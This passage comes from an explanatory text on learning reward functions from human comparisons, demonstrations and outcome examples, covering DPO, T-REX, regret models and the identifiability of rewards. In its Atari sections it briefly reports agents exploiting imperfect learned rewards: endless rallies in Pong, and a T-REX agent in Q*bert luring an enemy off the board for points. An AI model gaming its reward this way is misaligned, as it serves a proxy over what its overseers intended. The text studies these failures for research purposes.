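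Researchers had trained agents on people's ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks in 2017. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

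| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually only slightly less effective than the same number of error-free comparisons, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Q\*bert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
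| Running on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |

People found it easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact scores. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Training a language model without a separate reward model

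For a language model, the two attempts are two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. This requires at least two networks and a steady supply of new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to fit the language model to the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known formula for the best policy under the penalised objective:

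π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to calculate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. The loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ becomes

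−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

This expression contains only the policy and the reference model, and the reward function is implicit in the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose β = 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The implied rewards then differ by log 2 − log ½ = log 4, which corresponds to a person preferring the first answer 80% of the time.

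In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. Zeng and colleagues reviewed later evidence in 2026 and concluded that reinforcement learning still seems necessary to get the best performance from a model. In their example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer 0, and people prefer the first answer to the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss as soon as the second answer has probability 0, and the freed probability may go to the third answer, which nobody has judged. The explicit KL penalty used in reinforcement learning prevents this, because any probability on the third answer would make the penalty infinite.

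Both approaches depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which fails when annotators disagree in certain ways. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, three people each rank three answers consistently, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce that cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled data scores all three answers equally. One alternative learns the preference probabilities directly, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

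### One formula for three kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison, a demonstration and an observed state as choices that a nearly rational person makes from different choice sets. The probability of choosing c\* from the choice set C is

P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C, and β is again the person's reliability, not DPO's β. The function ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, turns each option into a trajectory so that the reward function can score it.

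As before, for a comparison C contains the two trajectories shown, and for a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have performed. For an observed state, C contains every state the person could have left behind, and ψ maps each state to all the past trajectories that end in it. The formula then uses the average reward of those trajectories.

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options, and the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations when the options are all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we know only how far a person's average choice falls short of the best one, the formula gives the distribution that adds no further assumptions.

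The table applies the formula to the cup with β = 1. The photograph shows the cup in the cupboard. The rug never keeps footprints, so the only other possible photograph shows the cup where it started.

| Evidence | Probability if g = 10, k = 5 | Probability if g = 0, k = 5 | Probability if g = 10, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner prefers going round to crossing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| The owner demonstrates going round | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
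| A photograph shows the cup in the cupboard | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

The two routes return 6 and 3 if delivery is worth 10, and −4 and −7 if it is worth nothing. The gap is 3 in both cases, so the comparison gives no evidence about the value of delivery. The demonstration and the photograph both give such evidence, because the owner could have stayed put for a return of 0.

The comparison reveals little about g because of the pair chosen. If the owner instead compared going round with staying put, they would prefer going round with probability 0.998 when g = 10 and 0.02 when g = 0. The choice of pairs therefore determines what the robot can learn, so whoever picks them needs some idea of what is still uncertain.

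The choice set of a comparison is known because it consists of the two trajectories the robot showed the owner. For a demonstration, the choice set is a guess about what the owner could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

### Judging what the learner actually does

People can use comparisons to rank behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as the backflip, and mistakes that no person would make. DAgger also collects corrections in the states the learner reaches, but its demonstrator must know the right action in each one. With comparisons, the owner can say that one clumsy attempt was less bad than another without knowing how to fix either.

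Comparisons work best if people keep making them throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. If the comparisons continue, a person can see clips of a new trick the agent has learned and choose other clips over them.

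### Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons

Comparisons convey information slowly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Comparing two clips of an agent moving at random also reveals little. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, the paper's agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

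They therefore first trained an agent to imitate a human player, then collected comparisons of the agent's play and trained it further on the reward learned from them. In some experiments, they also turned the demonstrations into extra comparisons by assuming that any clip of the human player was better than a clip of the agent just after imitation training. Across nine games, the combined method beat imitation alone on seven and outscored people on two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

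Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that had access to the game's score. Comparisons from people worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People sometimes favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward left it stuck repeating useless behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues found support for the same order in small grid worlds with simulated people. Their algorithm chose whichever question would narrow down the reward most. It did best by asking for demonstrations at first, when it knew little, and for comparisons later. A demonstration is chosen over many alternatives at once, so it quickly rules out most reward functions, while a comparison can distinguish between two similar reward functions.

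### Learning from a ranking of poor demonstrations

Comparisons can also make bad demonstrations useful. Suppose the owner is unsteady and steps on the rug three times on one trip, twice on another and once on a third, then ranks the trip with three steps worst and the trip with one step best. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes all three trips nearly optimal, so the reward it finds may penalize stepping on the rug only slightly. From the ranking, the robot can infer that fewer steps on the rug are better and try a trip with none, even though the owner never demonstrated one.

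*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. It cuts short clips from pairs of ranked demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better, which produces thousands of training pairs from about a dozen demonstrations. It then fits a reward network to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward needs no further human input.

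T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true scores, which makes the test easier than it would be with people. When online workers ranked the same demonstrations, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. When novice human players gave the demonstrations, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games.

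A high score doesn't always mean that T-REX learned an accurate reward from the ranking. In Q\*bert, it scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, but Brown and colleagues found that its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations showed this. In another game, Hero, T-REX scored zero.

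### A single reward for a language model's demonstrations and comparisons

The standard recipe for chatbots also uses demonstrations first and comparisons second, but it learns a reward only from the comparisons. Zeng and colleagues describe a method called AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), which fits one reward to both. It looks for the r that maximises

γ × (log-probability of the expert's answers under the best policy for r) + α × log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

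averaged over the data, where γ and α set the weight of each source. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It adjusts the reward to score expert answers above the model's current answers and preferred answers above rejected ones, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model on that reward. With γ = 0, AIHF reduces to the standard recipe of learning a reward from comparisons alone.

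Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting rewards on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The AIHF reward was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a reward fitted only to comparisons and 51.2% for the reward implied by DPO. AIHF's small lead came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, and it did slightly worse on chat. The base model was small (Mistral 7B), and both the demonstrations and the preference labels came from language models, so the test shows that the two kinds of data can support each other but not how well the method works with data from people.

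### Do people compare total reward or regret?

All these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead ask how good the decisions in the clip were. They measure this by regret. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(first state) − (total reward in the clip + V(last state))

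where V is the value of a state under the best policy. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise. Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry form but replaces total reward with negative regret:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose two clips each show one step from the robot's starting square, whose value is 6. In one, the robot starts round the rug, and in the other it steps backwards, away from the cupboard. Both steps earn a reward of −1, so under the total-reward model the owner is equally likely to prefer either clip. But the first step leads to a square worth 7, so its regret is 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0. The second leads to a square worth 5, so its regret is 2. Under the regret model, the owner prefers the first clip with probability 0.88, which seems closer to what a person would say.

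The two models can also disagree outright. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because its crash comes after the clip ends.

The choice of model also affects what the robot can learn. If all the clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change the total-reward model's predictions. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the robot would earn the most by never reaching the cupboard. The regret model's predictions would change, because different actions would now be optimal.

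To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total-reward model, and the rewards it produced tended to lead to better policies. This was despite a second batch of comparisons collected specifically to help the total-reward model, which had done worse than random behaviour without it.

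Some of the earlier Atari results fit the regret model. Christiano and colleagues noticed that in Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards passing another car, even before it earned points. But to calculate regret, the algorithm needs the value of the best policy under every reward it considers, which brings back the planning problem of IRL. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is put. Ibarz and colleagues had told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

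The two models agree when both attempts start in the same state and run to the end of the task with deterministic outcomes, because their regrets then differ by as much as their returns. Both models therefore give a probability of 0.95 that the owner, after watching two complete deliveries of the cup, prefers going round. They also agree about two answers from a chatbot if the conversation ends there, but not if one answer leaves the user better placed for the next question.

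## How much of the reward can unlimited data reveal?

After watching the cup's owner go round the rug, the robot could infer only that the reward for delivery is at least 4 and the penalty for crossing the rug is at least 2. A thousand more recordings of the same trip would not narrow these ranges, even if the owner always behaved exactly as the robot's behavioural model assumes. This is called partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is. Whether this is a problem depends on how the robot will use the reward it learns.

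### Grouping the rewards that produce the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function F that maps each reward function to the data a person with that reward would produce if they supplied it forever. Two reward functions belong to the same group if F gives the same data for both. With enough data, a learner can find the right group, but it can't tell from the data which reward function in the group is the person's.

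The intended use of the reward is another function, U, such as the best route through this room. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

F(R₁) = F(R₂) implies U(R₁) = U(R₂)

Three possible owners of the cup show how this works. Each step still costs 1, and each owner always takes the best route.

| Owner | Return for crossing | Return for going round | Return for staying put | Route taken |
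|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10, k = 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Round |
| g = 5, k = 500 | −497 | 1 | 0 | Round |
| g = 10, k = 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | Across |

The owners with k = 5 and k = 500 produce the same recordings, so their rewards belong to the same group. The robot doesn't need to tell them apart if it only needs a route through this room, because both owners want it to go around the rug. But if somebody blocks the detour, the owner with k = 5 would want the robot to cross the rug, while the owner with k = 500 would want it to stay put.

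The same idea lets us rank sources of data. One source is at least as informative as another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. Sometimes neither source's groups fit inside the other's, so each carries information the other lacks. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such sources leaves less uncertainty about the reward than either does alone.

### Potential shaping

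A reward function can change a great deal without changing anyone's behaviour. To apply potential shaping, choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives any number to each state and 0 to states where the task ends. Then replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The robot collects the potential of each state it enters and pays it back when it leaves. On a two-step path from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, with original rewards r₀ and r₁, the new return is

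[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. If the task ends at s₂, then Φ(s₂) is 0 and the return has fallen by Φ(s₀). The return of every other complete path from s₀ falls by the same amount, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change. On a path that never ends, the remaining potential term shrinks towards 0 because discounting multiplies it by ever higher powers of γ.

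For the cup, with γ = 1, suppose the potential is 6 on the rug and 0 everywhere else. The route across the rug then looks like this:

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start onto the rug | −1 − 5 = −6 | +6 | 0 |
| From the rug to the cupboard | −1 + 10 = 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Whole route | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The other two trajectories never touch the rug, so their returns stay the same too. A robot would behave identically under either reward function. But someone inspecting the new function would find no penalty for stepping onto the rug, and might conclude that the owner doesn't mind. The function h in AIRL is a potential of this kind.

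Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Skalse and colleagues worked out what else about the reward a learner can't determine from each data source.

### What demonstrations leave open

An owner who never errs reveals little. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function R₂ has the same optimal actions as the true reward R₁ exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

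E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. In other words, someone could invent a reward that fits by giving every state an arbitrary value, setting the rewards of the best actions so that they just achieve it, and making every other action fall short by any amount. This is why k could be 5 or 500. In states that the owner never enters, the reward is almost completely free. The only restriction is that it must not make entering those states worthwhile.

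An owner who makes mistakes reveals more if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann-rational model. With β = 1 and unlimited recordings, the robot would learn that the owner goes round on 95.0% of trips and crosses on 4.7%. The logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies is 3, which is the gap between the two returns. The gap is k − 2, so k is 5. The robot can infer in the same way from the frequency of staying put that g is 10.

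This calculation needs the right β. If the owner's β were 0.5, with k = 8 and g = 16, the three returns would be twice as large and the owner would make the same choices. It also relies on the designer's decision to include only a value for delivery, a penalty for crossing and a fixed penalty per step in the reward. A more flexible reward function could include potential shaping, which the recordings wouldn't reveal. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so it cancels when the model compares those actions.

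Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learner knows the person's policy in every state, noisy demonstrations determine the reward function except for exactly two kinds of change, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same. Suppose a step beside the rug leaves the owner on the floor half the time, with a reward of −1, and on the rug half the time, with a reward of −6. The average is −3.5. Swapping the two rewards keeps the average the same, so the owner would behave no differently.

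The theorem covers Boltzmann-rational people, who judge each action as if they would act optimally afterwards. It also covers people who follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. They expect to keep choosing with the same randomness, and they maximise their return plus a bonus for varied choices. Recordings of either kind of person also don't reveal the reward for anything that can't be reached from the starting state.

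Counting the unknowns gives a sense of how much remains open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered rewards that depend only on the state and action. A room with 100 squares and 4 actions has 400 such rewards. The person's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per square. Cao and colleagues proved that these can be the values of the squares. For any choice of values v, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

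r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ is 1/β. The last two terms are potential shaping with −v as the potential. The policy alone can't determine them because each choice depends on both the action's immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible.

None of this matters in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every reward function consistent with a noisy demonstrator's policy ranks all policies in the same order. An errorless demonstrator's policy determines which policies are best but, except in trivial environments, not how the rest compare. For example, the owners with k = 5 and k = 500 disagree about whether crossing the rug is better than staying put. The rest of the ranking matters when training fails to find the best policy,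 which often happens in difficult tasks.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can distinguish between rewards that demonstrations can't. Stepping onto the rug earns −6 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped reward. If the owner compares a clip of that single step with a clip in which nothing happens, the original reward implies that they will nearly always prefer the second clip, while the shaped reward implies indifference.

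Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every step that can occur, if people compare all possible clips of trajectories and err as the Boltzmann model predicts. The clips must vary in length and include single steps and empty clips. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of about equal length, so the theorem doesn't apply to their comparisons, which wouldn't reveal a constant added to every step's reward.

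If people compare only complete attempts, potential shaping can still change the reward without changing their judgements, but only if the potential has the same value in every starting state. Exact scores for complete attempts would reveal only that value in addition. Comparisons by a chatbot's annotators reveal less, because annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change their judgements, which is why Z(x) cancels in DPO.

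Judgements with this kind of noise reveal more than perfect ones. If the owner prefers going round in 95% of comparisons, the robot can calculate that the returns differ by about 3, but if the owner prefers it every time, the gap could be 3 or 300. Even without noise, more varied comparisons help. An owner with k = 5 would prefer a six-step detour to crossing the rug, be indifferent to a seven-step detour and reject an eight-step one. The robot could then infer that the penalty for crossing is five times the penalty for a step, but not how large either penalty is, because doubling every reward would leave the owner's answers unchanged.

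In some environments, error-free comparisons of trajectories reveal only their order. Suppose the owner ranks going round above crossing, and crossing above staying put. The robot then has to choose between crossing for certain and a gamble with equal chances of going round and staying put. If the returns, from best to worst, are 6, 3 and 0, the two choices are equally good. If they are 6, 5 and 0, crossing is better, and if they are 6, 1 and 0, the gamble is better. All three sets of returns fit the owner's ranking. Unlimited comparisons between gambles would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, which determine the better choice.

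For people who fit the Boltzmann model, comparisons of trajectory pieces therefore reveal the most, followed by comparisons of complete attempts, noisy demonstrations, and errorless demonstrations. This order describes what a learner could eventually know, not how fast it learns, so it is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are the better choice at first. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people judging each pair many times and on their mistakes following the Boltzmann formula exactly. Other kinds of mistakes may not reveal the sizes of the gaps.

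### Why a reward that works here can fail elsewhere

The true reward for the step beside the rug is −6 if the owner lands on the rug and −1 otherwise. Swapping the two numbers gives the same average while the owner lands on the rug half the time. If a new floor polish raises that chance to 90%, the true average falls to −5.5, but the average under the swapped reward rises to −1.5. A robot that had learned the swapped reward would therefore rate the step higher after the polish, although the step had become worse.

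The error can be arbitrarily large. A reward of about −133 for the floor and +126 for the rug also averages −3.5 at even odds, but it averages 100 when the chance of landing on the rug is 90%. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the learner can't detect S′-redistribution, then for any average rewards we choose wherever the dynamics change, some reward function produces them and still fits all the data. Skalse and Abate proved that after even the slightest change in dynamics, two reward functions in the same group can disagree about policies almost as much as any two reward functions can.

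This result concerns the worst reward function that fits, and a learning algorithm may well choose a better one. The worst reward functions also need extreme values when the change is small. For example, if the chance of landing on the rug rises only from 50% to 51%, an average reward of +100 requires rewards of about −5,179 and +5,172. A designer can exclude such cases by limiting the size of the rewards.

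A designer can also require the reward to depend only on the state and the action, which makes S′-redistribution impossible. But potential shaping is still possible, and the learned reward would then contain the average of γΦ(s′) under the old dynamics. Under new dynamics the average potential of the next state is different, so the terms no longer cancel along a path. A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. Shaping that cancels at γ = 0.9 leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) on every step at γ = 0.91. If the potential of a state is 1,000, that is 10 points, as much as delivering the cup. Skalse and Abate note that such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them.

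Comparisons transfer better to new dynamics. If the owner compares a clip that ends on the rug with one that ends on the floor, the answer shows which result is worse, and that ranking still holds when the odds change. The theorems above imply that noisy comparisons support this transfer if the discount factor is the same and the new environment contains no steps that were impossible or unreachable before.

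### Demonstrations from several environments

Changing the room reveals more about k, even when the owner never errs. An owner with k = 5 still goes round when the detour takes six steps, but crosses when it takes eight. Those two demonstrations show that k is between 4 and 6, whereas any number of recordings in the original room would show only that k is at least 2.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a binary search. They assumed that the person's own reward depends only on the state, and that the learner can add a known reward of its choice to each state. In every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, their own reward plus the added one is at least 0, and if they move, it is at most 0. Each demonstration therefore halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once.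 If the rewards all lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the required accuracy.

A household robot can't usually rearrange the world like this. Amin and colleagues therefore also considered a learner that takes tasks as they come and receives a demonstration only after a serious mistake. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, whatever the tasks are. It may still never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner can repeat what the person showed it, and the unknown parts of the reward don't matter until a new task depends on them.

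Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough when the demonstrators are noisy. Demonstrations in one environment determine the reward up to shaping under that environment's dynamics. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, ambiguity remains only if some shaping in one environment produces the same reward as some shaping in the other. For that to happen, two potentials Φ and Ψ must satisfy

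γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action, where the subscripts mark the two environments. In the room with 100 squares and 4 actions, that is 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, only constant potentials solve them, and the reward is then certain up to a constant. Different discount factors can also be enough. The constant is harmless in Cao and colleagues' setting because their tasks never end, but it could matter in a task that ends with a delivery.

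Even when demonstrations from two environments would identify the reward given unlimited data, a learner with finite data can recover the wrong one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which have rewards of 1 and 0. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. Together, these environments pass the test for identifying the reward, but a reward with its sign reversed explains the behavior in both almost perfectly, so a learner with finite data could easily settle on it. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent with that reward would tend to leave the state it should stay in.

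Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between the sets of shaping changes that the two environments allow. With larger angles, the learner can tolerate more error in the data and still find a reward that works under any dynamics. They also prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator can transfer to slightly different dynamics. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result about tiny changes, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards of limited size that depend on the state and action.

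The remaining practical problem is deciding which environments to request demonstrations in. A laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start by trying every available environment in turn. Once their algorithm has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how much the best policy in each environment would change if each part of that estimate changed slightly. It then requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still poorly estimated.

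In experiments by Villin and colleagues, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. They also proved that after n rounds, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. If part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any of them, no amount of data will reveal it, and an error may remain in any new environment where it matters.

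### Photographs of two shelves

Outcome examples have an ambiguity of their own, which would remain even if the person supplied endless photographs. Eysenbach and colleagues derive it from Bayes' theorem:

p(success | state) = p(state | success) × p(success) / p(state visited by the user)

The photographs show only how often each state appears among the successes, p(state | success). Suppose 80 of the owner's 100 photographs show a cup on a high shelf and 20 show one on a low shelf. Calculating each shelf's success rate also requires knowing how often the owner tried it.

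| Owner's attempts | Success rate of the high shelf | Success rate of the low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 160 on the high shelf, 20 on the low one | 80/160 = 50% | 20/20 = 100% |
| 80 on the high shelf, 100 on the low one | 80/80 = 100% | 20/100 = 20% |

The low shelf is better in the first case and the high shelf is better in the second, but the photographs are the same in both. More photographs would only confirm the 80-to-20 ratio. A record of the owner's failures would show which case is true.

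Without such a record, the recursive classification method assumes that the owner visits states as often as they appear in the robot's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods implicitly made the same assumption. In their example, a person usually puts things away at eye level while a robot mostly moves near the floor. If a tenth of the robot's visits were to the high shelf and the rest to the low one, it would estimate that the high shelf was 36 times as likely to count as a success (80/10 compared with 20/90), and would therefore favour the shelf that was harder for it to reach.

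The alternative is to prepare for the worst. Eysenbach and colleagues look for the policy that does best when the owner's visits are whatever would make that policy look worst. If q(s) is the share of its time that the robot spends in state s, its success probability in the worst case is

p(success) × (Σ √(p(s | success) × q(s)))²

Maximising this is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance between the photographs and the robot's visits:

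H² = Σ (√p(s | success) − √q(s))²

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. So if we ignore the time it takes to reach a shelf, the robot should use the high shelf 80% of the time and the low shelf 20%, as in the photographs.

| Robot's policy | Success if the owner tried 160 and 20 times | Success if the owner tried 80 and 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Always the high shelf | 50% | 100% |
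| Always the low shelf | 100% | 20% |
| High shelf 80% of the time, low shelf 20% | 60% | 84% |

The mixed policy never does worse than 60% in these two cases, but it gives up the chance of 100%. The robot also can't choose the easiest way to succeed. An owner who photographs cups on two shelves may mean that either will do, but the robot must keep using both, even if one is much harder to reach. Using both does mean that the robot will still succeed some of the time if the photographs of one shelf turn out to be mistakes.

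Eysenbach and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small navigation task with two groups of successful states. The robot went straight to the nearer group when it learned from a fixed dataset, but visited both when it kept collecting data with its latest policy. As it visited one group often, those states became more common in its data, which lowered their estimated chance of success and made the other group more attractive. The recursive method may therefore already behave somewhat like the cautious one, but the proof of this connection relies on strong assumptions and doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behavior.

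### What each source leaves open

The table assumes unlimited data from people who fit the model exactly, with a known β wherever they make mistakes.

| Source | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough if the dynamics change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errorless demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, and almost everything about states the person never visits | Yes | Not guaranteed |
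| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and unreachable steps | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Noisy demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, for rewards that depend on state and action | A constant | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces of any length | Impossible steps | Yes | Yes, unless impossible steps become possible |
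| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Potential shaping that is equal in all starting states, and unreachable steps | Yes | Yes, if the discount factor stays the same and no unreachable steps become reachable |
| Errorless comparisons | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except an order | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome examples | How likely each state is to count as a success, unless the learner knows how often the person visited it | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

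## What if people act, choose or judge wrongly?

Unlimited data can narrow down a reward function only if people behave as the learning method assumes. If they don't, more data can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a chair blocks the way round the rug, but the robot's model of the room omits it. The owner crosses the rug because there is no other way to deliver the cup. If the robot knows that g = 10, starts from even odds on k = 0 and k = 5, and uses β = 1, it gives k = 5 a probability of 0.05 after this trip. After a second crossing, the probability falls to 0.003. If the model had included the chair, the probability would have been 0.49 after the first trip, because an owner with either value of k would probably cross the rug to deliver the cup.

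### Mistakes about options, knowledge and plans

In the chair example, the learner is wrong about the person's options. In an essay on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner can also be wrong about what a person knows or is planning. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it.

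Plans are hard to learn from because their purpose may become visible only at the end. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work is equally unpleasant on any day, and finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on her choices with a model that allowed only for random errors. After six days of waiting, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because random error was the only explanation the model allowed for the whole sequence.

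Another model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. People with this tendency often put off work they care about. With this model, the algorithm never inferred with confidence that Alice didn't care.

Checking a model's predictions may not expose such errors. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring jobs predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small flaw could bring it below 99%, and an algorithm that looks only at accuracy would then choose the wrong model. The way the person does the job should also reveal the goal, which would help the better model. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but point out that such expectations have failed before, when programs that treated text as a sequence of words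 predicted the next word better than programs built on grammatical structure.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

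Suppose the table shows that the cup's owner walks around the rug unless the phone is ringing, and then crosses it. The robot can now predict every trip. But to do better than the owner, it needs a model of the owner's mistakes to tell whether the crossings are lapses or deliberate. More accurate prediction can't supply that model, because even a perfect prediction only reproduces what the owner does.

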